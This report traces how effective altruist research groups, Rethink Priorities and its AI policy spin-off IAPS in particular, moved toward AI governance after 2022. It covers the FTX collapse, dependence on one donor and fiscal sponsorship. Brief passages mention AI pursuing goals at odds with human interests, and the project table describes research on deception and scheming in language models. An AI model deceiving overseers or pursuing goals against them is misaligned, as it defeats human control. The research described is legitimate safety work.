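# How effective altruist research organizations moved toward AI governance and strategy after 2022

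## What prioritization organizations did before 2022

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. It grew in the early 2010s out of groups that advised donors, including GiveWell in the United States and Giving What We Can in Britain, whose members promise to give away a share of their income. Effective altruists sort the world's problems into broad cause areas, to which they assign money and staff. Most of these resources have gone to three areas: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks, which are events that could do lasting damage to the whole world, such as an engineered pandemic or an accident with advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

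Most donors start with a cause they already care about and look for a good charity within it. Effective altruists aim to be cause-impartial, which means choosing whatever does the most good, with no prior commitment to a cause area. This takes more research than a private donor can easily do, and several kinds of organization formed to do it.

### The kinds of organization

GiveWell studies charities and publishes recommendations. According to GiveWell's *Our Story* (2018), it began with eight friends in finance who tried in their spare time to work out where to give, and who found that private foundations would not share what they knew. In 2007 two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs and raised $300,000 from former coworkers to do the work full time. They soon settled on health and poverty in poor countries. In *Outreach Update for Board*, Arjmand and Hassenfeld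 (2022) estimated that GiveWell raised about $540 million in 2021, up from $236 million in 2020, and attributed the growth mainly to a few extremely large donors.

Rethink Priorities, which Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded in 2018, did research in several cause areas at once. Its staff answered questions that foundations commissioned and pursued others of their own choosing. 80,000 Hours advised people on which jobs do the most good. It published a ranked list of the most pressing problems, because the choice of problem shaped the rest of its advice. Donor advisers such as Founders Pledge gave wealthy individuals similar advice about their giving.

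Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker, and its choice of causes largely determined which questions other groups could afford to study. Open Philanthropy's *About Us* names Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as its main funders. The couple set out to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. Their foundation and GiveWell started the project in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and made it independent in 2017.

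Karnofsky moved to Open Philanthropy, and at an event in December 2017 he explained how its method differed from GiveWell's (transcript in GiveWell 2018). GiveWell wanted a strong case for each charity before recommending it. Open Philanthropy practiced "hits-based giving", which meant funding many projects, expecting a lot of them to fail, and hoping that a few successes would justify the rest. In its first years the staff mostly compared possible focus areas by importance (how much good a success would do), neglectedness (how few others work on the problem), and tractability (whether there is a plausible path to a result). They then hired a specialist to lead the work in each area they chose. Half of a specialist's grant money had to go to grants that Karnofsky and Tuna themselves believed in. Another 40 percent could go to grants they merely found plausible, and the specialist had wide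 discretion over the last 10 percent.

Under such a system, staff compare causes mainly at the start, and most then work within an area already chosen.

### Three kinds of prioritization

People in the effective altruism movement long used "cause prioritization" for all prioritization work. The *Cause Prioritization* topic page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, still covers both the search for the best causes and the comparison of projects across them. *Doing Prioritization Better* (2025), a post on the same site, uses three more specific terms.

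Within-cause prioritization ranks projects inside one cause area. A donor who has settled on global health may ask whether to buy bednets or vaccines. Both prevent deaths from disease, often in the same countries, so researchers can compare them on one measure, such as the cost of averting a death, and can often run trials to estimate it.

Cause prioritization ranks whole cause areas, such as global health and the risks of AI, against each other. Researchers can't run a trial on a cause area, so they score it on general features. *Which cause is most effective?*, an early list from 80,000 Hours, scored causes on importance, tractability and uncrowdedness, with 5 meaning very high relative to the others. Global health received 2, 5 and 3, and global catastrophic risks received 4, 2 and 5. Research into prioritization itself ranked first with 5, 4 and 5, though the staff warned that the order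 depended heavily on assumptions.

Cross-cause prioritization ranks specific projects from different cause areas against each other. A donor might compare bednets with a campaign for a law requiring companies to test their most powerful AI systems before release. Sam Hilton, who had run the effective altruism community in London, wrote in *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* (2020) that he could save a life for about £3,000. At that price, £3 million spent on bednets saves 1,000 lives. Suppose the campaign also costs £3 million, and the catastrophe it might help to prevent would kill all eight billion people alive. To save as many lives in expectation as the bednets, the campaign would have to lower the probability of that catastrophe by one in eight million. If the donor also counts 800 billion people yet to be born, a reduction of about one in 800 million is enough. No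 trial can detect changes that small, so the comparison depends on judgments about how likely the catastrophe is, what a law would change, and how much future people count.

Davis writes in *Introducing Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* that GiveWell does rigorous cost-effectiveness work in global health and Animal Charity Evaluators does the same for animal welfare, but no similar group compares those two fields with each other, let alone with AI risk.

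The boundaries between the three terms depend on how broadly causes are defined. One commenter on *Doing Prioritization Better* noted that comparing farmed with wild animals is within-cause work if "animal welfare" is one area, and cross-cause work if it is two. Similarly, if AI risk is a single cause area, a researcher who compares AI projects only with each other does within-cause work, however varied the projects. Another commenter noted that within-cause work may rest on an earlier comparison between causes. GiveWell's founders looked at fields such as education and found the evidence there unpromising before they concentrated on global poverty. The post's writers agreed about the early years but thought that specialists had increasingly stopped relating their work to any wider comparison.

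Cause prioritization and cross-cause prioritization both require looking beyond a single area. An organization's cause-comparing capacity is the total staff time it spends on the two.

### AI risk in the rankings before 2022

Some of the organizations that compared causes put AI near the top well before 2022. 80,000 Hours started with global health, where the best programs seemed over 100 times as effective as work on social issues in rich countries, according to its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. Its staff then looked for larger and more neglected problems, moving first to factory farming and then to the interests of future generations. They have ranked the risks of AI first since 2016. They recalled in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* that their profile of the problem had dealt mainly with the possibility that powerful AI would develop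 goals at odds with human interests.

According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours staff in 2016 rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, their lowest-rated area. The figure held only under their baseline assumptions, and they offered a quiz in which readers could enter their own. Someone who gives less weight to people not yet born could arrive at a very different ratio.

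In 2016, Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) assessed AI against each of the three criteria.

His case for the importance of AI rested on transformative AI, which he defined roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10 percent or more, and was more confident that the chance was at least 1 percent. He expected the consequences to be good on the whole, but worried about misuse by authoritarians or terrorists and about accidents in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. He did not think an accidental global catastrophe was especially likely, but he thought the stakes were high enough that even a low probability mattered.

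On neglectedness, he found only a few organizations working to reduce these dangers, most of them with ties to effective altruism and little contact with mainstream AI researchers. Tractability had long been his main doubt, since work done years ahead of a technology can easily prove useless. He changed his mind partly because it now seemed plausible that such a technology could arrive within 20 years, and partly because conversations with researchers had persuaded him that some technical problems were worth working on immediately. He also saw room for analysis of strategy and policy, now called AI governance, which deals with the rules, institutions and company practices that shape advanced AI.

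Open Philanthropy's commitment to AI was more in staff time than in money. Karnofsky wrote that senior staff time was the scarcer resource, that AI would get more of it that year than any other focus area, and that the organization would review the allocation in about a year.

Neither organization gave up its other causes. At the December 2017 event, Karnofsky named AI and pandemics as the two biggest catastrophic risks, and also described grants for farm animals, criminal justice reform and scientific research. 80,000 Hours still covered a variety of subjects on its podcast. An organization could therefore rank AI highly without pivoting to it, that is, without making a lasting change in what it paid its staff to work on.

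### Hilton's complaint in 2020

Hilton considered cause prioritization the most valuable idea effective altruism had produced. In 2020, while thinking about his next job, he looked for people who were developing it and found "a massive gaping hole". His definition of cause prioritization was broad and included new methods and comparisons of projects as well as rankings of causes. He scored the movement out of ten on five kinds of research.

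| Kind of research | Score | What Hilton found |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating many possible causes and comparing them | 5 | Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge studied causes one by one; they published little that compared them |
| Asking how different moral views change the ranking | 0 | No organization did this systematically |
| Choosing a cause when one has political power or media influence to use and not money | 2 | 80,000 Hours appeared to have done some of this in the past |
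| Going beyond randomized trials in global development, for instance to economic growth and policy change | 1 | GiveWell had planned to broaden its research and, by its own reviews, had failed to, for want of staff |
| Putting work on the long-term future on firmer ground | 6 | Open Philanthropy did the most; the Global Priorities Institute, an academic group at Oxford, had so far produced only philosophy papers |

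The scores add up to 14 out of 50, or 28 percent.

Hilton offered four explanations. A large funder can turn research directly into grants and a career adviser can pass it to an audience, but a new research group has neither money nor readers and must persuade others to act. Existing organizations tend to decide which cause is best and specialize in it, but to outsiders they still appear to cover the whole field, which discourages newcomers. The work needs people who know ethics, economics, history and international relations. And funders like to pick a cause and stay with it. Hilton's example was Rethink Priorities. Its co-founder had backed practical prioritization research at the outset, but its staff then worked mostly on animal welfare projects because that was where the funding was.

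Some replies corrected him. An 80,000 Hours staff member wrote that the organization had always had limited time for such research, aimed to spend about 10 percent of team time on it, and had not decided to cut it. Hilton then amended his text. A researcher at the Global Priorities Institute argued that useful prioritization seldom looks like a ranked list. Economists who study climate policy, for example, build a simplified model of the world and ask which mix of policies gives the best result. Effective altruists could do the same, the researcher wrote, so a search for lists would miss some relevant work.

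Others disputed the diagnosis. Several thought progress was slow because the questions were hard, partly because people disagree about moral theory and about when transformative AI will arrive. Hilton answered that AI strategy was also hard but had advanced much faster, which he took as a sign of a lack of effort. The disagreement matters for funders, because extra funding would achieve far more if Hilton was right.

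Hilton relied on websites and research agendas, interviewed no one at length, and based the scores on his own judgment. But the people best placed to contradict him largely agreed with his main point. The 80,000 Hours staff member was sympathetic to the view that the movement underinvested in this research, and the Global Priorities Institute researcher thought there was "surprisingly little really being done". Rethink Priorities also found little such work later, estimating in *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* that cross-cause work made up 2 percent of the movement's prioritization resources in 2025. Few people were comparing causes even before any organization turned to AI, so the movement could lose much of this capacity if a handful of them changed jobs.

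### Four routes from comparing causes to AI

Capacity of this kind can leave for AI in four ways.

Managers can reassign staff from comparing causes to working on AI while the organization keeps its name and most of its people. Outsiders may notice only that it no longer publishes certain kinds of work. 80,000 Hours announced such a change openly in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Its staff would do "little to no investigation" into careers in cause areas unrelated to AI. Open Philanthropy's allocation of senior staff time in 2016 was a milder case.

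A team can leave its parent organization and become independent, as Open Philanthropy left GiveWell in 2017 for reasons that had little to do with AI. When an AI team leaves, a smaller share of the parent's staff works on AI. The parent loses capacity to compare causes only if some of the people who left had been doing that work, or if donors who had funded it follow the team.

When an organization takes a new name and agenda, its donors are funding a different mission, even if the legal entity and many of the staff remain. An organization can also change its agenda and keep its name. One commenter on Hilton's post recalled that AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI development, was at first essentially a cause-prioritization organization. Its researchers wanted to compare work on AI with other causes, but AI had almost no published literature, while global development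 had a large one. They decided that they first had to find out how fast and how abruptly AI was likely to develop, so their attempt to compare causes led them to study AI itself.

Finally, an organization can close. It immediately loses its capacity to compare causes, and its staff leave for other work, some perhaps in AI. Whether a closure counts as part of the move toward AI depends on where the people and money went and what reasons the leaders gave, since a research group may also close because a grant ran out or a host institution withdrew its support.

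## Funding after the FTX collapse and the weight of one large donor

For most of 2022, effective altruist research groups could apply to two very large funders. One was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The other was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who said he was earning money to give it away. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which made grants for work on the long-term future, including AI safety.

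FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The Future Fund's staff resigned as the exchange failed and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. Groups lost the grants that the fund had promised but not yet paid. Those that had already received money could not spend it with confidence, because the bankruptcy estate might try to recover it.

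The collapse also left the movement with one dominant donor. In a 2024 EA Forum discussion, *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz wrote that when FTX appeared "it felt like plurality was happening", and that after the collapse he became fixated on the shortage of other large donors. He had never thought two large donors were enough, but he had expected more to follow.

Dependence on one large donor predated FTX. Campos and Schiff report in their chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Open Philanthropy had given $330 million by 2023 to reduce extreme risks from AI. The money paid to train young researchers, support academic work and start new organizations. Campos and Schiff argue that it also let Open Philanthropy spread its views on strategy through the groups it funded. They cite the Bankman-Fried scandal as evidence that a movement with a few wealthy donors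 takes on whatever risks those donors bring.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give, announced that it would leave some of the smaller areas it had funded on Open Philanthropy's advice. These made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. By default, it would also stop entering new causes. The foundation said that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

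The announcement did not list the areas, but one commenter on the EA Forum named wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally) and gene editing. Other accounts support most of the list. *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* confirms that Good Ventures no longer allowed Open Philanthropy to fund work on wild animals. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote that his staff had wanted to explore digital minds and that Good Ventures did not plan to pay for it. Gene editing is the least certain item, and the commenter did not know whether it included work on humans.

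Some readers assumed that Good Ventures was cutting animal work to pay for AI. Another participant in the discussion replied that the farmed animal budget would stay the same and that some of the areas Good Ventures was leaving were related to AI.

Moskovitz explained the exits in terms of attention and reputation. He wrote that he spent some energy on almost every cause he funded and found this harder when he lacked conviction. He was not yet persuaded that insects deserved money that could go to chickens, cows or pigs. He worried that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety concerns were about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. For the time being he thought AI safety deserved more of his attention, and he hoped this would not always be so. His own comparisons of causes affected more money than any published ranking did.

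The exits soon affected Rethink Priorities. Grants in the abandoned areas had supported much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months, according to a reply to the EA Forum question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. Another donor, The Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding.

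Good Ventures partly reversed itself in October 2025. It was again open to grants on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and some research on the long-run future case by case. Berger's notice did not mention invertebrates or wild animals.

### Spending on AI, 2024 to 2026

While Good Ventures was leaving these areas, Open Philanthropy's AI spending grew fast. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than Campos and Schiff count for all years up to 2023.

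Coefficient Giving gave over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50 percent from 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). AI work rose from about a quarter of the total to about a third. Funding for technical safety research grew fastest, from $46 million to $157 million.

Berger warned in the same letter, in March 2026, that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because starting new organizations takes up a lot of grantmakers' time. Within months his colleagues had made approval much faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and a $10 million grant to start an institute for mathematicians went through 12 days after the first conversation. The head of this grantmaking said they were hurrying partly because transformative AI might arrive within a few years. The other reason was that a wave of new donors might be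 coming, and groups needed time to grow before the money arrived.

Funding also grew outside AI. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, and Coefficient Giving also planned to increase funding significantly for global health and farmed animals. It set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, more than the year before. Research groups that stayed with global health could still hope for grants from the same donor.

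### Measuring funder concentration

Funder concentration is the degree to which a group of organizations depends on one or a few donors. The simplest measure is the largest donor's share of income, which is the fraction that would be lost if that donor left. Donors other than Good Ventures provided over $200 million of the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, so Good Ventures' share was about 80 percent.

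The largest share reveals nothing about the remaining donors. A group that gets 40 percent from one donor and 1 percent from each of 60 others is safer than a group with three donors at 40, 30 and 30 percent, because it can lose any one of the small donors and hardly notice. The Herfindahl index captures the difference. To calculate it, write each donor's share as a fraction, square it, and add the squares:

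- With shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent, the index is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66.
- With shares of 40, 30 and 30 percent, it is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34.
- With one donor at 40 percent and 60 donors at 1 percent each, it is 0.16 + 0.006, or about 0.17.

The index reaches 1 when a single donor provides all the funding. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized donors that would produce the same concentration, which is about one and a half in the first case, three in the second and six in the third.

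The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of donors, provides data for estimating the index for AI safety as a whole. Its compiler relied on public information and guesses, and warned that the table counts some money twice.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 72% | $1,000M | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $350M | 20% |
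| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $30M | 2% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 6% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 14% |
| All others | $29M | 5% | $50M | 3% |

If every smaller funder is counted separately, the concentration index for 2025 is about 0.54, which means funding was more concentrated than if two equal donors had given all the money. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million instead of the digest's $400 million lowers the index only to 0.51. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, the index will fall to about 0.38 even though Coefficient Giving's spending will more than double, because other donors' giving will grow faster.

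That improvement may be smaller than it appears. The forecast for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, assumes that it will direct as much in the second half of the year as in the first. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a group that studies AI companies may hesitate to take its money. The index also treats funders as independent, although they may share donors or follow each other's judgments. Moskovitz, for example, is also one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funds in the table. The index doesn't measure how likely a donor is to fail either, so FTX made the field less concentrated by this measure until the week it collapsed.

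The same calculation for a single research group requires its income by donor. *Rethink Priorities* (Davis, kierangreig and colleagues, 2025), a report on the organization's results and plans, divides its money by department, which does not show Open Philanthropy's share. An outsider could estimate the share for Rethink Priorities or 80,000 Hours by comparing the grants in Coefficient Giving's public database with the group's annual spending. These estimates need care because a grant often covers several years. For example, Coefficient Giving recently renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, with $68 million over three years. Counting the whole sum in one year would triple the apparent annual income from that grant.

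### How one donor's priorities reach research groups

A donor with a large share of the money can affect what researchers study without ordering anyone to study AI, partly through how it divides its own budget. Coefficient Giving splits its money among funds, most of which cover one cause or a few related ones, and among worldviews, which are sets of moral and factual assumptions, such as how much animals or future people count. In his letter, Berger described the traditional aim as making the last dollar in each fund do about as much good as the last dollar in any other, "within and sometimes across cause areas".

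Under this arrangement, neither the person who runs the farmed animal budget nor the person who runs the AI budget gains much from a study of whether animals deserve more money than AI. The study would mainly help the few people who divide the total. A research group that wants to compare causes must therefore persuade those people or find a fund willing to pay for research outside its own area. Davis and colleagues report that few donors support such comparisons. Berger also wants to focus less on trade-offs between funds now that nearly every fund is growing. He still expects some budget decisions in which one worldview's gain is another's loss, but this change in emphasis could weaken the largest donor's demand for comparisons.

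Restricted grants, which can be spent only on the project or cause the donor names, add to a large donor's influence. Davis and colleagues state that Rethink Priorities' main institutional funders typically give no unrestricted money. Open Philanthropy made an unusual offer to match up to $400,000 in unrestricted gifts, but it applied only to the global health department.

The rule matters because research that compares causes often starts before any donor has asked for it. Rethink Priorities used unrestricted money to start its Moral Weight Project, which estimated how to weigh the welfare of different species against each other. Comparing grants for shrimp with grants for people depends on such estimates. When a reader asked in late 2025 whether the organization planned more work of this kind, a staff member replied that none was scheduled but that dedicated funding would make it more likely.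 The staff member added that about $2,000 would be enough to plan a project, and the reader offered to provide it.

Rethink Priorities' global health team spent only 5 to 10 percent of its time on independent research in 2025, because commissioned projects covered their own costs and left little time for anything else. Donors' preferences can also limit how an organization uses unrestricted gifts. Rethink Priorities decided against spending unrestricted money specifically on invertebrates in 2026, partly because of the preferences of several donors who had given it.

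Organizations can also shift toward AI simply because their AI teams grow, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a research group has 20 staff, with five each on AI, global health, animals and comparing causes. Its AI income and AI team then grow sixfold, roughly as Coefficient Giving's AI spending is set to do between 2024 and 2026, while its other income stays the same. The group now has 45 staff, and the share working on AI has risen from 25 to 67 percent. The share comparing causes has fallen from 25 to 11 percent, though the same five people still do that work.

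In this example, the staff time spent comparing causes has not fallen. It would fall if the AI team recruited from the other five. Coefficient Giving makes this more likely by encouraging the AI groups it supports to raise salaries to compete for staff.

Researchers may also guess what a donor wants and avoid proposing anything else. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, an organization that supports the AI safety community, wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him, often in casual conversations, from building systems to bring in other donors. Moskovitz accepted in *An update from Good Ventures* that his decisions had a chilling effect, which he said he had not intended. Habryka was a critic aggrieved at losing funding, but Moskovitz's acknowledgment makes his account more credible. Berger told applicants that his staff would need stronger reasons to recommend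 grants that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention. Applicants who read this had a reason to leave unusual projects out of their proposals, and outsiders would see no refusal because the projects were never proposed.

### Other explanations for the move toward AI

If money was the main cause, the groups that depended most on Open Philanthropy should have moved furthest toward AI, moved after the grants arrived, and dropped the topics that the donor dropped. Rethink Priorities fits the last prediction poorly. It kept working on digital minds in 2025, when Good Ventures would not yet pay for such work, and expected to spend about $915,000 on invertebrates through the end of 2026 from grants and donations given for that purpose. But other donors had replaced at least part of the lost money, so its continued work on these topics shows the value of a second donor as much as the researchers'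 independence.

Researchers may instead have moved toward AI because they changed their beliefs about when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. If so, these moves should follow progress in the technology, and should also occur among people who gain nothing from them. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that AI would remain a focus area even if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years were negligible, but that it would not receive the same priority.

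Berger is a more recent example. He had spent most of his career at Open Philanthropy on health, US policy and other work outside AI, and had doubted that his colleagues' AI work was as important or tractable as they thought. He changed his mind because AI progress continued when he had half expected it to slow. He cautioned that expecting a trend to continue because it has so far is the kind of reasoning that can drive financial bubbles.

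It is hard to tell whether organizations moved to AI because their beliefs changed or because donors influenced them, since donors and applicants read the same evidence. A donor who comes to expect AGI soon can move a whole field, including researchers who disagree. The best test is whether groups with independent income turned to AI at about the same time as groups that relied on Open Philanthropy. If they did, the evidence about AI probably mattered more than the grants. Rethink Priorities' plan for a new AI Strategy team in 2026 fits either explanation. In September 2025 the team had only $15,000 and was still looking for $270,000 to employ two researchers for a year. The managers may have planned the team before raising most of the money because they had become convinced that the work was important, or because they had guessed correctly where grants were going.

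A shortage of people could have produced the same pattern. If AI companies and AI research groups are hiring away the researchers who would otherwise compare causes, funded posts for that work should stay empty. Some evidence from Coefficient Giving fits this explanation. Berger wrote that its job candidates could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies, and that three of its longest-serving AI strategy researchers had left in 2025. By late 2026, staff time, not money, was the main limit on its AI grantmaking. At Rethink Priorities, the evidence points more toward a shortage of money. Its global health team hired three researchers soon after demand outgrew its staff. The team that compares causes said it could expand with more funding, and it had only enough money for about six months, while the global health team had enough for over a year.

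Finally, some changes may have been made for operational convenience. An AI team may leave because its legal, hiring or payroll needs differ from its colleagues'. If so, teams in other causes should also leave when their needs diverge, and an AI team's departure should not change what the remaining staff study. Marcus Davis said that different support needs were one reason the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rethink Priorities' AI policy group, was becoming independent. Convenience can explain why that team left, but not why Rethink Priorities then planned another AI team. Davis explained the new team by saying that the institute concentrated on policy in Washington and that other work on AI still needed doing.

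## Rethink Priorities and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2023 to 2026

Rethink Priorities planned an AI Strategy team for 2026, which would have been its second AI team. The first had become the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that expected to spend more in 2026 than all of Rethink Priorities' own departments combined. Judging by its staff list alone, Rethink Priorities gave up AI governance in 2023, but its accounts show that the work expanded.

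### The first AI team

Rethink Priorities had researchers on AI governance by 2022. That year they published a study of how large language models spread from one developer to others, and helped organize a conference for people working on AI strategy and policy. By June 2023 the AI Governance and Strategy team had 11 staff. It had recently narrowed its work to four areas, most of them a few months old, and assigned nine people to them.

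| Workstream | Staff | Work in mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute governance (control of the computing power that AI needs) | 2, and hiring a third | Effects of US export controls on China's access to AI chips; chips with built-in limits on dangerous uses |
| China | 1 | Prospects for safety agreements between countries and for unofficial diplomacy |
| Lab governance | 3 | A new set of recommendations to AI companies every two to four weeks |
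| US regulation | 3 | Advice to think tanks, technical groups and officials with influence on policy |

The team's leaders split large studies into smaller ones and wanted most projects to end in a short briefing, because AI was moving so fast that long strategic studies soon went out of date. Governments and the public had become more concerned about AI than the leaders had expected, so a major US law on large-scale risks now seemed more achievable. The leaders therefore moved some effort from AI companies to governments, and from broad strategic questions to proposals that officials could use at once. They also wanted to promote particular proposals somewhat more, though they still meant to spend more time working out which were best than promoting them. They called most of these shifts small or moderate and thought they might later reverse some, for instance if officials became less receptive.

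The team prioritized only within its own cause, so none of this reasoning involved comparing that cause with others. Because its staff did not add to Rethink Priorities' capacity to compare causes, their departure could not directly reduce it.

The leaders attributed the changes to events in AI since October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and to officials' demand for more advice than 11 people could provide. That demand explains the team's shift from long studies to short briefings more easily than donors' preferences do, although the leaders did need more grants to hire.

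### From team to institute

In the second half of 2023, Rethink Priorities launched IAPS as a think tank with its own name and website. *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* listed three teams: AI regulation, compute governance, and international governance and China. Lab governance was no longer a separate team, although the page still referred to "four areas".

Much of the staff and agenda carried over. Zoe Williams, who managed research on lab governance in 2023, later became managing director of IAPS. Joe O'Brien, a research assistant in the same workstream, was still writing for IAPS in 2026. In late 2026 IAPS listed its areas of work as frontier security (the security risks of the most advanced AI), compute governance, and international strategy and China. Two of the three date back to the 2023 workstreams.

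After the launch, a reader on the EA Forum noticed that Rethink Priorities no longer listed anyone under AI Governance and Strategy or on its Existential Security team, which had worked on threats to humanity's survival. The reader asked whether hosted projects would now do all of the organization's work in these areas. A representative of Rethink Priorities replied that members of both teams were doing their work "under a new banner" that would give it more influence. The Worldview Investigations Team, which compares causes, would do the remaining in-house work on AI. The special projects program, which hosts outside groups, was supporting over 50 staff on AI projects, and the representative spent almost all of their own time on AI.

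The figure of 50 shows that Rethink Priorities was still interested in AI, but these were not all its own researchers. Most worked for projects with their own directors, which Rethink Priorities helped with fundraising, communications and strategy. According to the reply, Rethink Priorities did not pass unrestricted gifts on to special projects, so donors who wanted to support a hosted AI group had to name it. Unrestricted gifts could pay for the Worldview Investigations Team, among other things.

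### How fiscal sponsorship works

A new research group often has a grant offer before it has a bank account, a payroll or charitable status. Setting these up takes time, and many foundations give money only to registered charities. Under fiscal sponsorship, the group operates legally as part of an established charity. The donor gives the charity money restricted to the project, and the charity deducts a fee, employs the staff, signs the contracts and pays the bills. If the project later becomes independent, the charity can transfer the staff and remaining funds to the new organization.

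The Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded IAPS $572,000 in 2025, including $300,000 in matching funds, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, a third-party grant record. For this grant, the fund was distributing money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. IAPS was the grantee, but Rethink Priorities was the charity that received the money. The site's own check only partly matched the record to its source, so the amount is less certain than the organizations involved.

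Rethink Priorities also provided employment benefits to IAPS staff. Its *Benefits and Perks* (2025), a summary for those staff, states that Rethink Priorities "legally supports IAPS".

A project with no legal entity cannot sign a lease or employ anyone, so a landlord owed rent or a dismissed employee would have a claim against its sponsor. The sponsor must also make sure the project spends its money on charitable purposes, or risk losing its own charitable status. A careful sponsor therefore keeps the power to refuse a contract or stop a project, even if it never uses that power.

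IAPS's leaders normally choose its research. IAPS's *Governance* describes intellectual independence as a core value and rules out money from for-profit organizations. It also states that IAPS is accountable to Rethink Priorities' board of directors, so that board, which was also responsible for work on shrimp and malaria, had final authority over IAPS's agenda.

IAPS had closer ties to its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, than a typical hosted project did. It had begun as a Rethink Priorities team, and Peter Wildeford helped found both organizations. Davis and colleagues counted IAPS's work among Rethink Priorities' 180 research outputs for 2025 but left out the work of the other hosted projects.

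Speed is the main attraction of sponsorship for directors of new projects. The directors of the newly launched Centre for AI Security and Access wrote that sponsorship let them quickly receive tax-exempt funding and hire a research assistant. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, moved it from another sponsor and credited Rethink Priorities with helping him hire quickly, pay competitive salaries and keep his visa.

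### The special projects program in 2025

Davis and colleagues reported eight sponsored projects in 2025 and one contract for services only. They described seven of the projects.

| Project | Work | Focus on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Tests AI models for deception and scheming, including OpenAI models before release | Yes |
| Truthful AI | Studies truthfulness and deception in language models, and how they pick up harmful traits | Yes |
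| Centre for AI Security and Access | Promotes wider access to AI across countries while keeping safeguards | Yes |
| Vista Institute for AI Policy | Runs courses and workshops on AI law and policy | Yes |
| Global Challenges Project | Runs workshops for students on AI and biosecurity | Partly |
| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | Builds tools for forecasting and estimation | Partly |
| Consultants for Impact | Helps management consultants move into high-impact jobs | No |

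The eighth project may have been IAPS, but elsewhere in their report Davis and colleagues treat IAPS separately from the special projects.

The projects' forecast spending for 2025 was $7,695,887. The program had four full-time equivalent staff and cost $650,000 to operate, or about 8 cents per dollar of that spending, which fees from the projects covered. During the year it brought in 22 new employees and 10 contractors for the projects and obtained six visas. It also received 40 expressions of interest from groups that wanted a sponsor, five times the number of projects it was hosting.

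The hosted projects appear to have spent about a third more than Rethink Priorities' own departments, whose estimated expenses were $5.75 million. That figure excludes the fundraising team, the special projects team and a new team that works across departments. A fairer comparison is the $7.5 million core budget that Davis and colleagues set for 2026, assuming no growth, which is close to what the projects spent. On either figure, at least half of the combined spending went to groups whose research Rethink Priorities did not direct.

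Rethink Priorities did not pay its own researchers from the hosted projects' money, so growth in the program neither increased nor directly reduced its capacity to compare causes. Growth may have reduced that capacity indirectly, because a small organization has few managers and operations staff. Davis and colleagues wrote that preparing for IAPS's departure, along with changing US compliance rules, had put extra demands on operations, but they did not report that research suffered as a result. They planned to take on new projects in 2026, mainly ones that reduce risks from AI.

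### Wildeford's move and the plan to separate

Wildeford and Marcus Davis ran Rethink Priorities together from 2018, as it grew from two researchers to more than 60 staff. Davis became sole chief executive, apparently in 2024 (his first full year in the role was 2025), as the organization's AI projects grew. Rethink Priorities announced that Wildeford would stay to concentrate on AI projects and continue as chief advisory executive of IAPS, citing the organization's opportunities for growth, his expertise and interests, and developments in AI.

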